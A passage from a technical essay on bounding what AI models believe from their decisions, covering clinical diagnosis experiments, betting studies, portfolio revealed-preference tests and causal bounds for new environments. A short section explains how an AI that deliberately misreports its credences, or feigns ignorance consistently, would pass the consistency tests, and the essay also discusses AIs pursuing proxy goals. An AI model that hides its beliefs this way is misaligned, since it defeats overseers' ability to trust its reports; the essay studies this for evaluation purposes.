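Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases in each of the four settings, with five repetitions per case. The structural heart disease and diabetes settings use real records, while the infant fever and infant crying settings use probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations and stated no utilities, whereas Sun and colleagues stated them every time in their nine-threshold experiment. They asked each model whether it could make a diagnosis and what it would answer if it had to, which gave three possible actions (ill, healthy or defer).

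Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of setting and model. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability, then added the model's decision as a second predictor and checked how much the squared error fell.

| Fall in squared error | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
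| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

For comparison, the imaginary AI that picked out 24 of the 30 ill patients would score 29%. Predicting 0.30 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and using the AI's decisions as well reduces it to 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15. Only Llama on diabetes did as badly as this imaginary AI. GPT-5 with high reasoning averaged 4.9%, and in half of the 16 combinations the 95% interval for the improvement included zero or lay below it. Outside the heart disease cases, the strongest models' decisions used little information that was missing from their reports.

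The models did better on monotonicity. Choices were strictly monotone in 9 combinations, with a 95% interval for the margin wholly above zero. In 6 others, including all four diabetes combinations, choices were consistent with weak monotonicity. The only violation was Llama on fever, with a margin of −0.011. Llama also had the largest margin, 0.266 on crying, even though its decisions there revealed a good deal that its reports did not, which shows that reports can rank patients in a useful order and still omit information.

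Sufficiency can fail because a model's reports are noisy, so a failure does not show that the model is hiding what it believes. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the reported probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A model might have a credence of 0.2 that one patient is ill and 0.4 that another is, but report 0.3 for both. If it then diagnosed only the second patient as ill, its decisions would contain information that its reports lacked. Rounding the reports would have a similar effect.

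Training can also create such a gap. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, solely to make good decisions, and its decisions improved far more than its reported probabilities. Decisions can also be worse than a model's stated confidence would allow. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports that models stated useful levels of confidence but did not act on them, and so incurred much larger penalties than they would have otherwise.

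Yamin and colleagues tried correcting the reports to match the observed frequencies of illness. Sufficiency still failed in all 16 combinations, and the estimated failure grew in 15 of them. This is unsurprising, because a correction computed from the report alone cannot add information that the report lacks, and it can lose information by giving two different reports the same corrected value.

They also checked whether the reports were consistent with each other. If a model assigns equal probability to a patient being over or under 50, and reports a probability of illness of 0.5 for the older group and 0.1 for the younger, it should report 0.3 when the age is not given. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no single model was always the best. A model with inconsistent reports could still pass both decision tests,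 since the tests do not require the numbers that guide its choices to obey the laws of probability.

### What a pass leaves open

If a model passes both tests, its reports are one possible set of credences. Any rescaling that keeps the patients in the same order would also pass, as with Smolin and Wilder's fitted beliefs, so the tests establish only the order of the patients.

Even the direction of the ranking depends on an assumption. An AI that preferred wrong diagnoses, and so diagnosed illness less often the more likely it thought illness was, would also pass. So would an AI that chose by tossing a coin, because weak monotonicity allows constant choice shares. Requiring a strictly positive margin rules out the coin-tossing AI.

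Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. Even simple misreporting can go undetected, since an AI that halved every credence before reporting it would pass both tests. An AI that pretended not to recognise a disease would also pass if it kept up the pretence in its decisions. The tests do catch an AI that understates what it knows when asked for a probability but uses that knowledge when it acts.

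Knowing a range for r helps here. Suppose an AI that makes no mistakes and cannot defer switches from diagnosing health to diagnosing illness when its reported credence reaches 0.45. If r is between 2 and 4, its actual credence at the switch must be between 0.2 and 1/3. Either the AI overstates its credences or the assumed range for r is wrong.

Wilder thinks strong models nearly meet the conditions, so it is useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks like these. The evidence supports that modest conclusion, but it does not establish that a model reporting 0.30 has a credence of 0.30.

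### Recovering the costs from the reports

If the observer does trust the reports, they can use them to bound r. Suppose an AI treats a patient for whom it reports 0.15 but not one for whom it reports 0.10. Its threshold lies between the two, so r is between 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 and 0.90/0.10 = 9.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues do this statistically for the same four settings and models. They treat a model's reports as its credences and find the penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that make its decisions most likely under a logit model. Only the ratios between the penalties are identified, because doubling every penalty and the amount of noise leaves the likelihood of the decisions unchanged. They also asked each model what penalties it would use. The table gives the share of decisions that were optimal under each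 set of penalties.

| Model | Costs the model states | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

Fitted costs naturally do better, since the procedure chose them to match these decisions. A high score is also easy to get in some settings, because the models almost always deferred and a deferral cost near zero explains that perfectly. Still, the stated costs did so badly that an observer should not use them to set r. When asked, the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

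Putting a probability in the prompt made the models' decisions more consistent, but it also changed the preferences those decisions implied. The models acted as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of supplying the true probabilities. When they assumed that the penalties stayed fixed, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. When they let the penalties change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. This is a problem for any observer who supplies a probability to measure how an AI weighs its mistakes, then applies the result to cases where the AI forms its own credence.

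Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the fitted ratios in the right direction. Some fell short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. For GPT-5, 12.5% moved the wrong way with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reports could distort the fitted costs. Adding random noise that moved the reports by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5% under the ordinary prompt, and averaging five reports per case changed it by less than 2%. These checks deal with independent errors, but a distortion shared by all the reports is more serious. Suppose an AI makes no mistakes and treats whenever it reports a probability of 0.25 or higher. Its reports then imply r = 3. But if its reported odds are always twice its real odds, its threshold credence is 1/7 and r is 6. An observer who thinks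 the reported odds could be too high or too low by a factor of up to two should conclude only that r is between 1.5 and 6.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger conflicts between reports and choices. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence in events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models then saw the market's probability and had up to $100 to bet, with instructions to maximise either a linear or a logarithmic utility function. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases. All but one of the models always chose the right side when they bet on a fair coin at unfair odds, so most of them understood the task.

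Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.70 for an event, the market probability is 0.40, and the model bets that the event will not happen. Under linear utility, the bet implies that its credence c is at most 0.40. The model's unknown risk attitude hardly matters here, because risk aversion can reduce a bettor's stake but cannot make a bet with negative expected value attractive. The model may have revised its credence after seeing the market probability, but moving from 0.70 towards 0.40 would still leave its credence above the market's. State-dependent utility could explain the bet if money were worth much more to the model when the event did not happen, but it is hard to see why that would be true for so many unrelated questions.

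Pal and colleagues also ran a test with an unknown threshold. They gave the models trivia questions and a search tool to use only when unsure. Since each model might understand "unsure" differently, they checked only whether the models searched less often as confidence rose. The models usually did, but for most of them the relationship was far from perfect, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was almost none.

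A well-calibrated model did not necessarily act on its confidence. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, but 0.51 with task performance. The correlation with task performance fits the better results of the stronger models that Smolin and Wilder tested later.

Pal and colleagues think two explanations probably both apply. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the credence that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed credence to measure. If the first is right, an observer should discard the report of 0.70 and keep the bound of 0.40 from the bet. If the second is right, combining the report and the bound would not describe any credence the model ever had.

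## Portfolio choices when only risk aversion is assumed

An observer who knew little about an AI's utilities could learn little about its credences from the clinical cases, but can learn more from portfolio choices. When an agent divides a budget between two assets that pay out in different states of the world, its purchases can bound its credence even if the observer assumes only that the agent does not seek risk and values money equally in both states.

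### What one purchase implies

Suppose exactly one of two states will occur. A unit of asset 1 pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and a unit of asset 2 does the reverse. The prices are p₁ and p₂. An AI with credence c in state 1 spends its whole budget on x₁ units of asset 1 and x₂ units of asset 2, choosing the amounts that maximise

c u(x₁) + (1 − c) u(x₂).

Let u′(x) be the marginal utility of money, meaning how much a little more is worth to an AI that will already have x. At the best purchase, the AI cannot gain by moving a little money from one asset to the other. This is the first-order condition:

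c u′(x₁)/p₁ = (1 − c) u′(x₂)/p₂, or c/(1 − c) = (p₁/p₂) × u′(x₂)/u′(x₁).

An AI that does not seek risk has a concave utility function, so its marginal utility never rises as the amount grows. If the AI buys more of asset 1 than of asset 2, then u′(x₁) ≤ u′(x₂), so its odds on state 1 are at least p₁/p₂. If it buys less of asset 1, its odds are at most p₁/p₂. When the two prices sum to 1, these bounds become c ≥ p₁ and c ≤ p₁, respectively.

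Suppose the AI buys more of asset 1 than asset 2 when their prices are 0.6 and 0.4, but less of asset 1 than asset 2 when their prices are 0.7 and 0.3. Its credence in state 1 is then between 0.6 and 0.7.

The same bounds follow without calculus. At prices that add up to 1, a budget of 20 buys 20 units of each asset, which pays 20 for certain. If c were below 0.6, buying more of asset 1 than asset 2 at a price of 0.6 would pay less than 20 on average and add risk, so a risk-averse AI would not do it. This argument also covers an AI that puts everything into one asset, for which the first-order condition may not hold exactly.

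Each purchase therefore works like a threshold decision with threshold p₁, however risk-averse the AI is. In the ticket example, declining a ticket gave no upper bound unless we assumed linear utility, because the AI might have declined only to avoid risk. Here, any money the AI doesn't spend on asset 1 goes to asset 2, so buying less of asset 1 is a bet against state 1.

### Comparing purchases

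The interval from 0.6 to 0.7 is only an outer bound, because it ignores how much the AI bought. Suppose its budget is 20 each time and it makes these purchases:

| Prices | Units of asset 1 | Units of asset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 17 | 27 |

Write r for the odds c/(1 − c). The two first-order conditions give

u′(5)/u′(30) = r/1.5 and u′(17)/u′(27) = (7/3)/r.

The range from 5 to 30 contains the range from 17 to 27, so marginal utility must fall by at least as large a factor over the first as over the second. So r/1.5 ≥ (7/3)/r, which means r² ≥ 3.5 and c ≥ 0.652. The sharp bounds are [0.652, 0.7]. Intuitively, the AI bought far more of asset 1 than asset 2 when asset 1 cost 0.6, but only somewhat less of it at 0.7, so its credence must be closer to 0.7 than to 0.6. If it had bought 22 and 17 units at the first prices and 14 and 34 at the second, the same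 reasoning would have given [0.6, 0.652].

Other assumptions about utility give different answers from the same two purchases.

| Assumption, in addition to expected utility | Identified set for c |
|---|---|
| More money is better | (0.5, 1) |
| Utility is also concave | [0.652, 0.7] |
| Marginal utility is x^(−ρ) for some ρ ≥ 0 | about 0.68 |
| Utility is logarithmic (ρ = 1) | empty |

In the first row, the AI may be risk-seeking. It spent 20 on 30 units for state 1 and 5 for state 2, when swapping the two amounts would have cost 15. If state 1 were no more likely than state 2, the cheaper purchase would have been at least as good and left money to spare, so c must be above 0.5. Any c strictly between 0.5 and 1 fits if utility rises steeply enough at the right amounts.

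In the third row, only ρ ≈ 0.20 fits both purchases, and that value determines the credence. With logarithmic utility, the AI would spend a share of its budget on asset 1 equal to its credence c. It spent 90% the first time and 59.5% the second, so no single credence fits both purchases. An observer who saw only one of them and assumed logarithmic utility would have reported a credence of 0.90 or 0.595, and both are outside the range that concavity allows.

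### The condition that purchases must satisfy

*Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the exact condition under which a finite set of purchases fits some credences and some concave utility function. The condition concerns lists of pairs of unequal amounts from the data. A list is balanced if each state and each purchase appears as often among the larger amounts as among the smaller ones. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the larger amount's asset divided by the price of the smaller amount's asset. The condition is that the product of the price ratios is at most 1 for every balanced list.

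The reason is that the first-order condition makes the marginal utility of each amount equal to

(value of extra budget in that purchase) × price / credence.

Concavity means the larger amount in a pair never has the higher marginal utility. Multiplying the ratios over a balanced list cancels the unknown credences and budget values, leaving only the prices. Echenique and Saito prove that passing this test is also sufficient.

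For example, suppose an AI buys 20 and 10 units at prices of 0.7 and 0.3, then 20 and 40 units at prices of 0.6 and 0.4. The pairs are 20 > 10 from the first purchase and 40 > 20 from the second. The product is (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 1.56, which violates the condition. The first purchase implies a credence c ≥ 0.7, and the second implies c ≤ 0.6. Although the purchases conflict with expected utility, some utility function over pairs of amounts fits both, because the AI could not have afforded the second purchase when it made the first.

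Echenique and Saito's example shows that an empty identified set need not mean the agent lacks a credence. An agent buys 2 units of each asset when asset 1 costs 1 and asset 2 costs 2, then buys 8 units of asset 1 and none of asset 2 when both cost 1. Asset 2 has become relatively cheaper and the agent has more to spend, yet it stops buying asset 2. No combination of a credence and a concave utility function can explain this. But an agent that considers the two states equally likely could make both purchases if it ranked the resulting lotteries by some rule other than expected utility.

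Taking logarithms turns the first-order conditions into linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. With two states, the lowest and highest log odds that satisfy these constraints give sharp bounds on the credence.

These are joint tests of expected utility and risk aversion. Echenique (2019) points out in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* that an expected utility maximiser that likes risk could fail them. Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou developed a method that does not assume concave utility, but it is hard to compute when the credences are unknown.

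### Equal holdings and sets of priors

In the max–min model, also called maxmin expected utility, an agent values an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Suppose the agent's priors for state 1 run from a to b. The worst case is a if the agent holds more of asset 1, since a makes state 1 least likely, and b if it holds more of asset 2. When the prices add up to 1 and the price of asset 1 is between a and b, holding more of either asset loses money on average under the worst-case prior, so the agent buys equal amounts.

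An expected utility maximiser with smooth, strictly concave utility buys equal amounts of both assets only when p₁ equals its credence. Equal holdings over a range of prices therefore suggest a range of priors. Suppose an AI buys more of asset 1 than of asset 2 when p₁ is 0.50, equal amounts at 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66, and less of asset 1 than of asset 2 at 0.75. If it follows the maxmin rule and has smooth utility, a is between 0.50 and 0.58 and b is between 0.66 and 0.75.

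A single credence could produce the same pattern if the utility function had a kink. Suppose each purchase has a budget of 20, so that equal holdings always mean 20 units of each asset, and marginal utility just below 20 is K times what it is just above. Equal holdings are then best whenever

r/K ≤ p₁/p₂ ≤ rK.

A K of about 1.19, with a credence of about 0.62, is enough to cover prices from 0.58 to 0.66. An AI might have such a kink if it needed exactly 20 units to pay a bill. The experimenter can make this explanation less plausible by varying the budget, because an AI that still held equal amounts would need a kink at each of those amounts.

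Echenique and Saito's condition allows such kinks. They also prove that with two states and two purchases, maxmin expected utility with concave utility fits exactly the same data as expected utility. Data with more purchases can distinguish the two models, but maxmin still cannot explain some conflicting choices. For example, if an AI buys more of asset 1 than asset 2 when asset 1's price is 0.7, but less of asset 1 than asset 2 when its price is 0.6, the first purchase requires every prior to be at least 0.7 and the second requires every prior to be at most 0.6.

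For the same reason, the outer bounds still hold under maxmin, where the purchases of 30 and 5 units and of 17 and 27 units place every prior between 0.6 and 0.7. The sharper lower bound of 0.652 no longer holds, because a set of priors running from 0.6 to 0.7 fits both purchases. Under E-admissibility we can infer less from the data, because each purchase constrains only one function in the credal set, as the ticket purchase did.

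### People who do not know the probabilities

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) gave people budgets like these without telling them the probabilities. The subjects were 127 students in a laboratory and 764 members of a US survey panel. From the panel, the main analysis included only the 501 who used a desktop or laptop computer. Each subject divided 100 tokens between two events under 20 sets of exchange rates. In one version, the events depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions. In the other, they depended on whether a simulated stock price would rise, fall or stay within a band. The panel saw only the stock version.

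Some questions set the first of the three outcomes against the other two, and others set the first two against the third. An expected utility maximiser must use the same credences for both kinds of question. Two consecutive questions allowed a basic check, because they had the same exchange rates but the first account's winning event was larger in the second question. Over 70% of the students put at least as much into that account in the second question, and about 90% did so if we allow an error of five tokens. In the panel, the shares were about 60% and 78%.

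The researchers then tested whether any utility function, any expected utility function, or any maxmin function could explain each person's choices. The last two tests assumed concave utility.

| Test | Share of the 501 panel members who passed |
|---|---|
| Some utility function | 44.3% |
| Expected utility | 1.8% |
| Maxmin expected utility | 2.0% |

Allowing a set of priors explained the choices of one more person. The laboratory results were similar. Fewer than 10% of the students passed the expected utility test in either version, and none passed it in the stock version. The pass rates for maxmin were the same.

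One slip can make a subject fail an exact test even if they otherwise follow the theory, so the researchers also measured how far each person's choices were from expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, had shown that this distance can be read as errors in perceived prices or as beliefs that vary from one purchase to the next, among other equivalent readings. If beliefs vary, the average panel member's odds would have to change by a factor of about 2.6 between budgets, for instance from a credence of 0.38 to one of 0.62. The earlier repair for conflicting threshold decisions similarly let a language model's credence move between prompts, but people needed a lot of movement. Maxmin reduced the average distance only from 1.610 to 1.603, where 0 would be a perfect fit.

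Most people bought less of an asset when its relative price rose, but not consistently enough to fit expected utility. Echenique and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs may depend on what they are choosing, but not in the pessimistic way that maxmin requires. These results make it hard to justify using the maxmin rule to infer a range of priors from a person's purchases, but they do not rule out other models with sets of priors.

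### More room for sets of priors

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) find a larger role for such models. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 purchases of three assets. Subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 added up to 2/3.

This design can reveal a conflict that a design with two assets cannot. Suppose a subject buys more of asset 2 than of asset 1, even though asset 2 costs more. By the argument about swapping the amounts, the subject must think state 1 is less likely than state 2, which has probability 1/3. If the subject also buys more of asset 2 than of asset 3 when asset 3 is cheaper, its credence in state 3 must be below 1/3 too. The credences in states 1 and 3 then add up to less than the required 2/3, so no single prior can account for both purchases, but a set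 of priors can.

Dembo and colleagues scored each model by how much of every budget they could keep while removing all conflicts with the model. A score of 0.9 means they had to shrink the budgets by 10%. Because the experiment treated states 1 and 3 alike, their main single-prior tests gave each of the three states a probability of 1/3. They also checked other single priors, and equal probabilities fit about as well as any.

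| Model | Share of subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28.6% |
| A model that weights the better and worse unknown payoffs differently | 39.6% |
| Any rule that prefers better lotteries under equal probabilities | 44.8% |
| Upper limit for symmetric models with several priors | 68.2% |

The weighted model in the second row includes maxmin as a special case. It explained the choices of 42.9% of subjects better than the single-prior rule in the third row, while the single-prior rule did better for 44.8%. The last figure is a ceiling for a whole class of models, so a particular model in that class may not reach it. The extra flexibility improved the fit less for simulated subjects who had a single prior and made random errors than for real subjects, which suggests that the models captured more than noise.

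One subject held nearly equal amounts of assets 1 and 3 in almost every purchase. Expected utility scored only 0.660 for this subject, even though the test allowed any continuous, increasing utility function, including kinked ones. The weighted model scored 0.852. With 50 varied budgets, a kink in utility is a poor explanation for this kind of hedging.

Differences between the two studies help to explain their conclusions. Echenique and colleagues tested maxmin itself and required concave utility. Dembo and colleagues measured approximate fit, did not require concavity and considered a broader class of models. Their subjects could also avoid the unknown probabilities while still taking some risk, by holding equal amounts of assets 1 and 3 and a different amount of asset 2.

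Even when a model with several priors fits an agent's purchases well, the purchases may not determine its set of priors. Dembo and colleagues describe an agent that puts weights of 1/2 on the utility of the worse unknown payoff, 1/3 on that of the known asset and 1/6 on that of the better unknown payoff. This could be a pure maxmin agent whose priors for state 1 run from 1/6 to 1/2. It could also be an agent whose priors for state 1 run from 0 to 2/3 and who gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4. Both would make the same purchases, so an observer must assume something about the agent's pessimism to recover its beliefs.

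### Budget tests on language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early budget experiment on a language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 tasks, and the researchers repeated these tasks 100 times in each of four domains. In the risk domain, the goods were assets that each paid with a known probability of 0.5. The model's choices were more consistent than those of 347 people, but they became less consistent when the researchers expressed prices differently or offered a list of options.

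Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk task with four newer models, again with a known probability of 50%. They scored consistency with utility maximisation by shrinking budgets, as Dembo and colleagues did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5-7B 0.980 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.953, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 in similar human experiments. The two smaller models became less consistent when one prompt contained all 25 tasks or when they had to pick from a list.

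These scores show only that some utility function roughly fits the choices. The human panel averaged 0.97 on the same index, yet almost nobody passed the expected utility test. The index allows for conflicts between choices by shrinking budgets, but conflicts between credences come from the slopes of the budget lines, which shrinking does not change. A score of 1.000 is therefore weak evidence that a language model has a credence that its purchases could bound.

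More recent results on consistency are mixed. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing among assets with different returns and risks ranked them with almost perfect consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model, version and domain. For example, Wang and colleagues found that personas did not affect consistency, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles reduced it substantially. *Revealed Rationality* also notes that the tests by Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so tests with more of both might find more conflicts.

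The experiments by Chen and Wang and their colleagues gave the models the probabilities and tested whether their choices were consistent, so they did not measure credences. But known probabilities are useful for checking the assumptions behind the bounds. A risk-averse model that accepts a probability of 0.5 should never buy more of the more expensive asset than of the cheaper one. If the model passes that check, an experimenter could replace the coin toss with an event the model has to judge, such as whether a patient is ill. Varying the prices and the budget would then bound the model's credence in that event.

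## A medical AI moved to a new environment

So far, the observer could watch the AI make choices about the event in question. But before deploying an AI, an observer often wants to know what it believes about a situation it has never faced. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an AI's behaviour in one environment narrows down what it could believe about another.

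### Causal models and grounding

A structural causal model has a probability distribution over hidden causes and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. The intervention do(Z = 1) replaces the equation for Z with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting a variable can therefore have different consequences from observing it. For example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a machine need not (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

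Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI acts as if it had such a model and maximised expected utility under it. They call the AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision there. Grounding may be a reasonable assumption for an AI that has learned by trial and error in that environment. It is a form of rational expectations, which Manski found implausible for people, but it applies only to the training environment.

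### Five kinds of patient

In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Unlike in the earlier clinical cases, the observer knows the AI's utilities, which are 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A variable Z records which of two ranges the patient's blood pressure is in. A hidden cause divides patients into five equally common kinds.

| Kind of patient | Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
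|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1.

Kinds 1 and 4 had Z = 1 anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both, which is 0.4 of all patients, and treatment 0 works only for kind 4, which is 0.2. The other three kinds make up 0.6 of patients. The training data never show how they respond when Z is 1, so grounding does not limit what the AI believes about them. After the intervention, the AI's credence that a patient will recover is therefore

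- between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 with treatment 1;
- between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 with treatment 0.

The preference gap is the first credence minus the second. It is lowest if the AI believes that, for all the unseen patients, treatment 1 would fail and treatment 0 would work, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The opposite belief gives the highest value, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The identified set is [−0.4, 0.8], compared with [−1, 1] before any data. Since it includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

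These bounds are sharp, because an AI could hold either extreme belief and still be right about everything that happens in training. The observer can calculate them from how common Z = 1 is and how often each treatment works among patients who have it, without identifying the five kinds.

James Robins and Charles Manski used the same reasoning around 1990 to bound treatment effects, filling in each missing outcome with its lowest and highest possible value. Bellot and colleagues apply it to what an AI believes.

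More generally, suppose a share q of training patients have Z = 1, and the treatments work for shares s₁ and s₀ of them. The gap is then between

q(s₁ − s₀) − (1 − q) and q(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − q).

In the example, q = 0.4, s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.5, which gives 0.2 ± 0.6. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the training patients had Z = 1.

If the AI also sees some information c about the patient before choosing, the bounds must allow for the possibility that the intervention changes which patients show c. The lower bound on the expected utility of decision d becomes

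E_d[Y | c, z] P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)),

where Y is the utility and the subscript d marks values observed under decision d. Suppose half of the patients with Z = 1 show c, and treatment 1 works for all of them. The known successes are 0.2 of all patients, but the 0.6 with Z = 0 might also show c after the intervention and fail to recover. The lower bound is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

### What the AI's choices contribute

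The conclusion here depends almost entirely on grounding. The AI must try both treatments so that the observer can see how patients respond, but its preference between them in training adds no information, because grounding already implies that preference.

Without grounding, that preference would not bound the gap at all. Suppose an AI believes that treatment 0 works exactly when Z = 1 and treatment 1 exactly when Z = 0. If it knows that 40% of patients have Z = 1, it correctly expects treatment 0 to work for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so it prefers treatment 1. But if a drug fixed Z at 1, the AI would expect treatment 0 always to work and treatment 1 always to fail, a gap of −1. A grounded AI can't hold this belief about the treatments, because it also knows how each one performs among patients with Z = 1.

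A choice in the new environment is more informative. If a grounded AI chooses treatment 0 there, its credence in recovery must be at least as high with treatment 0 as with treatment 1. The first credence is at most 0.8 and the second at least 0.4, so both must be between 0.4 and 0.8, and the gap is between −0.4 and 0. If it chooses treatment 1, the gap is between 0 and 0.8, but each credence on its own could still be anywhere in its original range.

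### Changing the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues repeat the example under other assumptions. In each row below, the two numbers are the lowest possible values of one treatment's advantage over the other.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Grounding within 0.1 (estimated by sampling) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounding within 0.1 (exact calculation) | −0.6 | −0.9 |
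| Proxy goal, with a parameter of 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Unspecified shift | −1 | −1 |

**Approximate grounding.** Here, the probability the AI gives to any event in training may be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues drew random probabilities within this limit and kept the lowest gaps they found, but we can also calculate the minimum directly. Under exact grounding, the first bound is

P₁(Z = 1, recovers) + P₀(Z = 1, does not recover) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

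where the subscript is the treatment. The AI could believe that each of these probabilities is 0.1 lower, which gives −0.6. For the second bound, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2 and 0. The first can fall to 0.1 but the second can't fall any further, so the bound is −0.9. Random sampling can miss the worst case and report an interval that is too narrow. This is a more serious error than using an outer bound, because the interval may leave out the AI's actual belief.

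Suppose the AI pursues a proxy goal, its own notion of success, instead of recovery. The parameter of 0.9 means that when a patient recovers, the AI counts this as a success with a probability of at least 0.9. The AI might also count any number of patients who don't recover as successes, so the parameter is not a correlation. By the AI's standard, treatment 1 succeeds for at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients, while treatment 0 might succeed for everyone. The first bound is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and by the same reasoning the second is 0.18 − 1 = −0.82. The second bound is only slightly below −0.8 because treatment 1 worked for every training patient with Z = 1.

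Suppose the AI learns that something will change how patients' blood pressure arises, but not what it will be. It might believe that every patient's Z will flip. Training never shows how a patient would have responded with the other value of Z, so the AI could expect any outcome. Bellot and colleagues prove that no training data can narrow the gap in this case.

The observer can recover some information by telling the AI how common Z = 1 will be. Suppose the new patients are older and 90% of them have Z = 1. By the earlier bounds, treatment 1 would fail for at most 0.6 of all patients if Z were 1, so patients who have Z = 1 and for whom treatment 1 works make up at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 of the population. Patients who have Z = 1 and for whom treatment 0 works make up at most 0.8 of the population. Among patients with Z = 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least (0.3 − 0.8)/0.9,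 or about −0.56.

The paper's formula gives a lower bound of (0.1 − 1)/0.9 = −1. But treatment 1 can work for at most the 0.9 of the population who have Z = 1, which raises the bound to (0.1 − 0.9)/0.9, or about −0.89. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not always sharp.

Assumptions about causal structure can narrow the bounds on the gap much more. If the AI believes that no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and recovery, it expects the drug to make all patients respond like those who already had Z = 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so the gap is exactly 0.5 and the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that a milder version of the assumption, which holds only among patients with the same value of another observed variable, also tightens the bounds.

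### Data from several environments

An AI may also be grounded in environments where someone has already carried out part of the new intervention. Suppose the hospital will fix both blood pressure and diet at 1. In ordinary training, 30% of patients have both at 1, and among them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The gap is then at least

0.30 − (0.15 + 0.70) = −0.55.

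Now suppose the AI has also trained in a clinic that fixes every patient's diet at 1. There, 80% of patients have both variables at 1, with the same success rates. The bound becomes

0.80 − (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.20,

and the observer can rule out treatment 0.

The new data can't make the bounds worse. When the clinic fixes one variable at 1, patients who would have had both at 1 anyway still do, so the observer keeps the information about them and learns about others. If neither environment gives better data on both treatments, the observer can bound one treatment's success with data from the first and the other's with data from the second. The paper states that the resulting test is exact for any number of environments, but its proof covers only two. With more, the test may give only outer bounds.

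### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some beliefs are about what would have happened to the same person in different circumstances. Under counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair to someone if its expected utility would be the same if they had belonged to another group. The fairness gap is the expected utility they would have had in the other group minus their expected utility in their own group.

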